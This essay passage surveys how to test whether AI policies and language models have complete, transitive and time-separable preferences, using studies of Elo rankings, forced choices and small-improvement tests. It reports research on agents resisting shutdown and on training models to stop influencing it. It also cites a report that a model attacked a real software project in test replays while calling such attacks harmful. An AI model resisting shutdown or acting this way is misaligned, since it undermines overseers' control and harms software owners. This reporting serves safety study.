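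The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything persists through a conversation, because he thinks the transcript and the similarity of the weights provide too little continuity. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also carries forward its own processing of the earlier text. In Llama 3 70B, a model much smaller than the leading ones, each prediction after 100 words or word fragments draws on 64,000 separate links to them. Beckmann and Butlin favour the single run over the weights, but they also take characters seriously, partly because training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can give it a malicious character in unrelated situations.

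An agent is useful for inferring preferences if a simple set of goals predicts its choices well. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a similar test for attributing beliefs and desires, provided we do not divide the system too finely into separate agents. Otherwise, an analyst could remove any inconsistency by assigning the conflicting choices to different agents.

### What training on a summed reward shows

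Designers usually train systems to earn a high total of rewards. Even if this is a good way to train a system, the resulting policy may not rank outcomes by adding up their value in each period. Pitis notes that computer scientists adopted the discounted sum of rewards largely for practical reasons, for instance because it allows precise theorems.

Suppose a designer trains a robot with a reward of 1 for each left turn, added up over the run, and the robot learns to always turn left. Training could have produced a competent planner that values left turns, or a habit of turning left with no goal behind it. Both earn the highest possible total, so we can't tell from the training reward which one we have.

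Training may also fail to distinguish additive from non-additive preferences. The agent in the coin-toss test that valued the square root of the total ranks sure sequences the same way as an agent that maximises the total, but ranks gambles differently. If training includes only choices between sure sequences, both agents will earn the highest score on every choice.

A sum of rewards can also represent preferences that are not separable if the rewards depend on the past. An analyst therefore has to examine a policy's choices, including choices unlike those it faced in training, to find out whether its preferences are additive.

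### What is easier than with people

An analyst can return a learned policy to exactly the same state and have it repeat a choice as often as necessary. If the policy chooses left in 70 per cent of 1,000 repetitions, the margin of error on that figure is about 3 percentage points. People asked the same question repeatedly may get bored, change their minds or remember their earlier answers.

If the system keeps a memory, the analyst can usually reset it, which makes it practical to measure how consistent a language model's choices are without one answer influencing the next. The students in Benjamin and colleagues' study could remember their earlier choices and may have changed some just to be consistent. The analyst can also alter the environment to reduce the ambiguity due to shaping, or start the system in situations it would never reach on its own.

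Repeated trials can still leave an agent's preferences unclear, however. If each run of a language model is a separate agent, a 70–30 split across 1,000 fresh conversations could mean that every agent is undecided, or that 70 per cent of them firmly prefer left. The randomness may also come from training, since some methods reward unpredictability to keep the system trying every action. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies even when the analyst knows the policy perfectly, so better measurements of behaviour cannot overcome it.

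Looking inside the system might help to identify its preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand whose opponent is betting confidently. If she wants money and judges her chances by the cards, she expects to win, so she matches his bet rather than folding. If she wants him to win and judges by his confidence, she expects to lose and also matches it. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning, written out as a computer program, would show which estimate she used and whether she hoped to win or lose.

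This works only if the program's labels are accurate. A variable called "chance of winning" might represent something else. A neural network's internal quantities have no labels, so the analyst would first have to work out what they represent.

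## Testing completeness and separability in learned policies

Choices alone cannot reveal which goal a policy has, but they can show that its behaviour breaks a particular rule, such as transitivity. Since 2025, researchers have run many tests of this kind on language models. Most check whether a model's choices fit a single ranking, and few directly test completeness or separability over time.

### Choices between tasks

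Anthropic measures which tasks its new Claude models prefer. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes two tests. In one, Anthropic created families of tasks that differed in a single respect, such as difficulty, and measured how often the model chose each task over a fixed set of reference tasks. The model avoided harmful tasks and chose tasks more often the more invention they required. It also slightly preferred harder tasks, but less so when they were very hard.

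In the other test, the model chose between pairs of realistic tasks over 50 rounds, and Anthropic used the results to give each of 3,640 tasks an Elo rating, the kind of score that chess players have. If two tasks have ratings R₁ and R₂, the standard Elo formula gives the probability of choosing the first as

1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

This is the logit model from the ten-choice example on a different scale. It gives every task a number, so the ratings form a complete ranking whether or not the model being tested has complete preferences. The tournament also left most pairs untested. There are about 6.6 million pairs of tasks, and if each task appeared once per round, 50 rounds would cover at most 91,000 of them.

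The forum post *Do LLMs have stable preferences* notes that Anthropic had already used Elo ratings in its 2025 system card for Claude 4. The post describes a similar test that included "Do nothing" among the tasks. This gives the ratings a useful reference point, since the model would presumably rather avoid a task that loses to doing nothing. But the model still has to choose one of the two options, even if it cannot rank them.

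In *Mind the Gap* (2026), models could answer "Equal" or "Depends" to a moral dilemma instead of picking an action. The researchers excluded both answers when ranking the models' values and reported separately how often models gave them. A test of completeness should also separate the two answers from each other, because "Equal" suggests indifference, while "Depends" covered cases where the model could not decide.

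However, models may not use such an option when they should. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026), models read a list of someone else's preferences and answered questions that the list did not settle. The correct answer was "can't decide", but models almost never gave it, even when the researchers wrote the list in ordinary language. The questions were not about the models' own preferences, but if a model ranks options for another agent without any basis, its willingness to rank options for itself is weak evidence that it has a ranking.

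### Utilities fitted to forced choices

*Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, popularised a more ambitious method. The researchers repeatedly asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer, and fitted a utility function to the answers. The fit was better for more capable models, and the researchers concluded that increasingly coherent values emerge as models become more capable.

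Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6 Plus. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94.4 per cent of its other choices. The researchers then tested whether these utilities affected the quality of the models' work. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition, in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry won. The researchers compared entries written for an outcome the model had ranked high with entries for one it had ranked low. Three other models judged the quality without knowing which was which.

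Across 8,400 pairs, the entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which could be due to chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. Urging the models to make an effort improved quality in 25 of the 28 combinations, so they could have done better work. Consequences did matter in one case, as models wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful than when the prompt mentioned no outcome.

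This is good evidence that a utility function can predict a model's answers to one kind of question without predicting its behaviour elsewhere, but the models may still have preferred some outcomes to others. A conscientious translator might do equally good work for two charities while preferring one of them, especially if the donations were imaginary.

### Rankings that change with the wording

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) objected to similar claims about the cultural values of language models, which researchers often measure with survey questions written for people. Khan and colleagues tested whether the results reflect the model or the survey's design, whether answers on some issues predict answers on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a particular culture. They found significant problems with the survey method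 and recommended routinely checking its robustness.

Newer experiments measure how much a ranking depends on presentation. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok, which of two moral violations was worse. The violations concerned seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness and physical care, which form 21 pairs. They presented each pair in both orders, using stories at six levels of severity, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total.

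In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's more probable choices fitted a single ranking. Tossing a coin for each of the 21 pairs of principles would produce a single ranking only about once in 416 attempts. But the model followed its ranking with a probability of at least 90 per cent for every pair in only 8 sets. Reversing the order of the options changed the results in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one of Grok's sets, violations of physical care went from most serious to second least serious.

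A ranking can come entirely from a bias towards one position. If the experimenter always lists the principles in the same order, a chooser that always picks the first option will make perfectly transitive choices, and reversing the order will reverse its ranking.

Averaging over presentations doesn't solve the problem. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five appeared to have a consistent ranking, and these rankings were very similar. But the averaged rankings did not match any of the individual sets. An invented example shows how this can happen. The table gives the percentage of times a model prefers the first option to the second.

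| Comparison | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| b or c | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| a or c | 40 | 80 | 60 |

The majority choices form a cycle under each wording. The averages still rank a above b and b above c, but the model does not follow this ranking under either wording.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) attributes cycles to a language model switching between several consistent rankings. Wasson and colleagues also tested a mixture of rankings, which fitted only 13 of their 60 sets. The two findings are compatible because a mixture may predict choices better than one noisy ranking does without fitting them exactly.

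Models are more consistent when the options differ only in a few numbers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, gave twelve models choices between investments described by an average return and a measure of risk. They presented each pair in both orders and corrected for position. When a model preferred a to b and b to c, they checked whether it also preferred a to c, which would happen 50 per cent of the time if it chose by coin toss. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 86 per cent of the time, and the other eleven models did so at least 95 per cent of the time.

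The strength of these preferences was much less stable. Most models strongly favoured one label when both labels stood for the same investment. Adding a third investment, worse than the other two, often changed the odds between those two. Buchanan and Foster score this on a scale where 1 means no change and 0.5 means the odds tripled, for example from 50–50 to 75–25. Average scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.92. Their "completeness" score measures only how reliably a model answers with one of the labels on offer, so a model that always answers "A" or "B" gets a perfect score even if it has no ranking of the options.

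In practice, models are most often used as choosers to judge other models' writing. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) found that GPT-4o's judgements of long answers broke transitivity in 4.7 per cent of tests, Llama-4's in 12.2 per cent and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3 per cent.

### Choices from a budget

Economists have an older test of consistency based on choices within a budget. Suppose a shopper has $10 each week. In the first week, apples cost $1 and loaves of bread cost $2, and the shopper buys 2 apples and 4 loaves. In the second week, the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys 4 apples and 2 loaves. In each week, the other week's basket would have cost only $8. The first choice suggests that the shopper prefers the first basket, and the second choice suggests the opposite.

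The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a chain of several baskets. As *Revealed Rationality* (2026) explains, the economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function explains them all. An efficiency index measures how serious the violations are by how far the analyst must shrink the budgets to remove the contradictions. The shopper's index is 0.8, because the two choices would no longer contradict each other if each budget were $8.

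Perfect consistency is a demanding standard. *GARP-EFM* (2026) applied the test to 154 people who had each made 50 choices, and only 20 passed. Applying the test to a language model requires more interpretation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the theory assumes one agent with explicit budgets, while researchers treat a prompt as the budget and the model's text as the basket. The survey also found that nobody had run the test on models trained with newer alternatives to the standard method of learning from human feedback. *Revealed Rationality* recommends giving the model a fixed role within each batch of questions, so that the analyst does not mistake differences between roles for inconsistency.

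Passing GARP does not establish completeness. A shopper with no ranking of apples against bread could buy the same basket every week out of habit whenever it was affordable, and an analyst could fit a utility function to those purchases.

### Testing for completeness

A better test of completeness would adapt the small-improvement test to an agent whose choices are partly random. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) came close to this. They took 100 statements from *Utility Engineering* and wrote three worse and three better versions of each. They compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each, using 16 models or settings. If a model's preferences are coherent, improving a statement should never make the model choose it less often.

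When two versions of the same statement competed directly, models chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. But when successively better versions were each compared with a fixed statement, only 59.5 per cent of the series showed no drop in preference as the versions improved. Larger models were not always more consistent. Without written reasoning, that share was 41.3 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 54.1 per cent for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that *Utility Engineering* overstated how coherent the models' values were.

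The measure is strict because one small dip fails a series. If a model's true win rate rose from 10 to 90 per cent over the seven versions, with 20 independent answers at each step, chance alone would make the series fail more than half the time. Ajayi and colleagues reduced this problem by setting the models' randomness to zero, and report that most win rates were close to 0 or 100 per cent. They acknowledge that some neighbouring versions may have been too similar for the models to tell apart.

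Claude Opus 4.6 chose the better version in over 98 per cent of direct comparisons, yet the versions' average win rate against the fixed statements hardly changed as they improved. We would expect this if the model could not rank the statements against each other, but also if it had strong preferences, because a statement that is much worse than its competitor will keep losing after a small improvement. To distinguish these explanations, the test has to start with options that the agent chooses about equally often.

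Such a test would have three steps:

1. Find two different options, A and B, that the agent chooses about equally often in both presentation orders.
2. Create A+, a slightly better version of A, and check that the agent prefers it to A.
3. Offer A+ against B many times, using a fresh copy of the agent each time, and see whether its share of the choices rises.

Suppose A and B have the same utility and A+ is better by 0.1. A chooser that follows the logit model, with utilities measured in units of its noise, will pick A+ over A with probability

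1 / (1 + e^(−0.1)) ≈ 0.525.

An agent that is indifferent between A and B will pick A+, an improved version of A, over B as often as it picks A+ over A, because only the difference in utility matters. An agent that cannot rank A against B should almost always take A+ over A, since A+ is plainly better, but replacing A with A+ should not change how often it chooses B.

Detecting the difference between 52.5 and 50 per cent takes about 3,100 trials, if we want an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. This assumes that the agent would otherwise choose A exactly half the time. If the analyst has to measure that share as well, each comparison needs about 6,300 trials.

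A further problem is that an agent with complete preferences may also find a plain improvement easy to notice. If A is a job and A+ is the same job with slightly better pay, the agent can compare them by looking only at the pay. Comparing A+ with a different job requires it to weigh unlike things, and its choices may be noisier. There are then three patterns to tell apart:

| Agent | Chooses A+ over A | Chooses A+ over B |
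|---|---|---|
| Complete ranking, the same noise in every comparison | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| Complete ranking, plain improvements easy to notice | Nearly always | 52.5% |
| A and B incomparable | Nearly always | 50% |

The comparison with A cannot separate the last two agents, so telling them apart depends almost entirely on a difference of 2.5 percentage points in the comparison with B. An analyst who ran 200 trials and found no clear change might conclude that the options were incomparable, when the test was too small to detect the difference.

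Larger improvements make the difference easier to detect. Under the logit model, an improvement of 0.5 raises A's share of choices to 62 per cent, which takes only about 130 trials to detect, and an improvement of 1 raises it to 73 per cent. The agent's choices should shift gradually as the improvement grows if its preferences are complete. If they are incomplete, improvements within some range should make no difference, just as Ana could not rank law against music over a range of salaries. Making A slightly worse, or improving B instead, should also make no difference within that range.

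The test would also benefit from a third option, C, that differs from A as much as B does but that the agent can rank against A. If improving A makes the agent choose it more often over C but not over B, the analyst has some reason to think that the problem lies in the comparison with B. A complete ranking could still produce this result if the agent ignored small differences between A and B, as the coffee drinker ignores one lump of sugar. The test can therefore make incomparability the better explanation without ruling out others.

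For some models, the analyst can read the probability of each answer directly instead of estimating it from thousands of trials. Buchanan and Foster did this with models whose weights are public, and Wasson and colleagues did the same for the first word or symbol of each answer. A single calculation then shows a shift of 2.5 points, but a change in wording or order may cause a larger shift. The analyst should therefore repeat the comparison with many wordings and report each result before averaging.

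### Agents trained to lack some preferences

Another way to study incompleteness is to train it into an agent. Elliott Thornley's shutdown proposal, which motivated Petersen's work on incomplete preferences, is to train agents to have no preference about how long they run before shutdown, but still have preferences between outcomes that take the same amount of time. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that agents often resist shutdown to gain something later, and that an agent with no preference for a longer run would lack this motive.

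*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward function for this purpose and tested it on simple agents in one small maze. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended it to neural networks in hundreds of mazes and to language models. In each maze, the agent collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. It plays the same maze several times in a row, but cannot see or remember how long its earlier runs were.

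On run number i, collecting a coin of value c earns a reward of

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where a is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of possible lengths, m is the greatest value of coins available in a run of that length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9 and there are two possible lengths. On the second run, repeating the first run's length multiplies the reward by about 0.95, and switching multiplies it by about 1.05. The agent would earn most by alternating, but it cannot remember what it did last. Its best policy is therefore to choose the length at random and then collect as many coins as possible.

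Cullen and colleagues measure randomness with a neutrality score. With two possible lengths, an even split scores 1 and always choosing the same length scores 0. A usefulness score measures the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. In mazes the agents had not seen in training, the neural networks scored about 0.75 on both measures. The language model scored 0.96 for neutrality and 1.0 for usefulness.

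An agent could choose between run lengths at random because it is indifferent between them, so randomness alone does not show that its preferences are incomplete. Coin values provide better evidence. In one prompt, the agent could reach a coin worth 2 in a short run or a coin worth 4 in a long run. An agent that cared about coins and was indifferent to length would always choose the long run. An agent with the intended preferences would choose the length at random but always take the best coin available at that length. The language model's scores show that it came close to behaving this way.

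However, the neutrality score cannot replace the small-improvement test, because it stays close to 1 even when the agent chooses one length more often. A 62–38 split scores about 0.96, and a 52.5–47.5 split scores 0.998. To look for a hidden preference, the analyst would have to increase the value of the long run's coin and check whether the agent chose long runs more often. Even if it did not, a complete ranking could explain the result. The reward formula divides each coin by the best total available in a run of that length, so the agent might rank outcomes by the *share* of available coins collected. A perfect short run and a perfect long run would then be equally good.

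*Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, a later account of the same project, adds a test in which language models could accept a loss to influence when shutdown occurred. Training reduced the average probability of doing so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. Influencing shutdown was the most likely choice in more than half of the prompts before training and in at most 1 per cent afterwards. The training therefore affected behaviour in a new kind of situation, but the models still chose to influence shutdown fairly often.

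### Testing for separability over time

None of the language-model studies described so far tests whether preferences are separable over time. Buchanan and Foster's six tests all concern single investments, and the other experiments compare outcomes, tasks or answers without varying what comes before or after them.

A direct test would keep a choice the same and change only what comes before or after it. Suppose a language model has to choose between a maths problem and a short story as its next task. In one condition it has just finished three maths problems, and in another, three stories. The options and everything that follows are the same in both. To test the effect of the future, the analyst keeps the past fixed and changes the task the model will receive afterwards, whatever it chooses now. If the model's preferences are separable, it should rank the two options the same way in every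 condition. Detecting a change from 50 to 60 per cent in how often it chooses one option takes about 390 trials in each condition.

The analyst should distinguish a change in how often the agent chooses an option from a reversal of its ranking. If the agent that values the square root of its total payoff follows the logit model, it chooses 10 over 4 about 76 per cent of the time when it has received nothing so far, and about 57 per cent when it has already received 100. The change shows that the agent isn't adding up separate utilities and choosing with constant noise. But it prefers 10 to 4 in both cases, so its ranking of sure outcomes may still be separable. To find out how it ranks gambles, the analyst would also need the coin-toss test.

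Changing the past can also change what the agent knows. After three maths problems, a language model may infer that the user wants more maths, and choose accordingly. The analyst can reduce this problem by telling the model that the earlier tasks were selected at random. Placebo conditions that change an irrelevant detail of the past, such as the user's name, would also help. If these changes shift the model's choices as much as changing the earlier tasks does, the result is probably an effect of wording.

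A policy that chooses actions using only its current observation will always pass the half of the test that concerns the past. If two histories lead to the same observation, the policy receives the same input after both, so the probability of each action is the same. The policy passes because of the information it lacks, so the result doesn't tell us what it values. If Mira lost her memory every night, her choice of dinner on Tuesday wouldn't depend on what she ate on Monday, even if she would have wanted variety had she remembered.

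The agents in Cullen and colleagues' experiment are a practical example, because their designers prevented them from seeing the lengths of their earlier runs. A language model that starts a new conversation without a record of earlier ones is another. The analyst could describe past tasks in the prompt, but reading that it has solved three maths problems may affect a model differently from solving them in the same conversation, so both are worth testing.

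A policy without memory can still fail the future half of the test if its observation includes information about what comes next. Pitis's agent whose discount depends on its action would fail this way, because its ranking of current actions depends on what comes afterwards.

### What could stand in for deliberation

Most of these tests record something like an untutored choice. Wasson and colleagues, like Buchanan and Foster, measured the model's answer before it wrote any reasoning. Letting the model reason at length first is the obvious counterpart of deliberation, and Ajayi and colleagues did this with six models. The table gives the percentage of series in which a model never chose a statement less often after an improvement.

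| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Reasoning made five of the six models more consistent. Each comparison was a separate request, so the models, unlike the students in Benjamin and colleagues' experiment, could not copy their earlier answers. But a model could still become more consistent by applying a simple rule, such as always choosing the option that affects more people. The rule might reflect what the model values, or it might be a convention the model learned in training for answering such questions.

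Ajayi and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes existing values easier to use but does not create them. They note that reasoning helped least on the topics where models were least consistent, such as religion and personal freedom. This is weak evidence, because religion had only one series of statements and personal freedom had three. By contrast, among the three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning helped the least consistent one most.

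An agent's reasoning can also change what its choice seems to show. Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to choose between changes to its own treatment, such as being consulted about its training, and improvements in how helpful it was. It chose the changes to its treatment 25 per cent of the time, but in 71 per cent of those responses it reasoned that the change would benefit users. When Anthropic excluded these responses, the figure fell to 13 per cent. An analyst who saw only the choices might have overestimated how much weight the model gave to its own treatment.

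Researchers can also ask the model to reconsider its conflicting choices, and include placebo prompts about choices that already agree, as Benjamin and colleagues did with students. If the model revises both kinds equally often, it is reacting to being asked. If it revises only the conflicting choices, it may have recognised a mistake, or it may have learned that it should be consistent.

Because analysts can copy and reset a model, they can investigate this further than with people:

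- They can show different copies different conflicts. If the copies share a preference, their revised choices should agree with each other more than their original choices did.
- They can reverse the order in which the conflicting choices appear. If this determines which one the model changes, it is probably just making its answers match.
- They can show the model invented choices and say that it made them. If it defends or repairs these as readily as its real ones, its revisions are poor evidence of what it preferred before.
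- They can test the revised ranking on new questions and in tasks where the model has to act, without reminding it of the earlier discussion.

The last check matters because a model's considered judgement may not guide its conduct. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that Claude Mythos 5 often called attacking a real software project harmful when asked about it separately, but carried out such attacks in replays of the test.

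Even a stable ranking that guides behaviour could be a direct result of training. Buchanan and Foster trained a small Llama model to choose investments according to either of two attitudes to risk, and it learned both accurately. Ajayi and colleagues propose using their test as a training signal to make models more coherent. A model trained this way would probably do better on the test, but we could no longer use its score to judge whether it would have become coherent without that training.

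A trained preference is not obviously less real, since people also acquire many preferences from their upbringing. It is more useful to distinguish a disposition to favour particular outcomes from a disposition to give matching answers. Both make a model more consistent, but only the first lets us predict which outcome the model will favour when nobody has shown it a conflict.

Asking the model is unlikely to settle the matter. When Anthropic interviewed Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances, the model warned in 93.9 per cent of its responses that it might be answering positively only because it had been trained to. Anthropic doubts that this warning comes from advanced self-awareness, and suggests that the model may have learned it from texts about how training could make such reports unreliable. All three copies of the model that read a draft of this explanation objected to it. We can't use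 their objections to decide who is right, because training could have produced them too.

### What a finite number of choices can refute

One clear counterexample can refute a general rule. If a model reliably prefers a maths problem after a story but a story after a maths problem, and the analyst has ruled out differences in information and wording, its preferences between those tasks are not separable over time. If it reliably prefers a to b, b to c and c to a under the same wording, no single transitive ranking describes its choices. An analyst can always keep the rule by describing the options more finely, as with Joe's "cake at the front", or by assigning the conflicting choices to different characters, but the rule then becomes less useful for predicting the next choice.

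Passing a test supports a rule only for choices like those in the test. If an analyst draws 300 sets of three tasks at random and finds no cycles, the true rate of cycles is probably below 1 per cent. Anthropic's 3,640 tasks form about 8 billion sets of three, so tens of millions of them could still be cycles. The result also does not apply to tasks of a different kind, or to prompts that give the model a different character.

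Completeness is even harder to establish, because forced choices never directly reveal a missing preference. Any record of choices that fits a complete ranking could also come from an agent that lacks some of those preferences and chooses by habit where it has none. If those habits respond to small improvements, the agent will also pass the small-improvement test. Conversely, an agent with a complete ranking can appear to find options incomparable if it makes the right pattern of errors. Armstrong and Mindermann identified this same ambiguity between goals and errors, and collecting more choices does not remove it.
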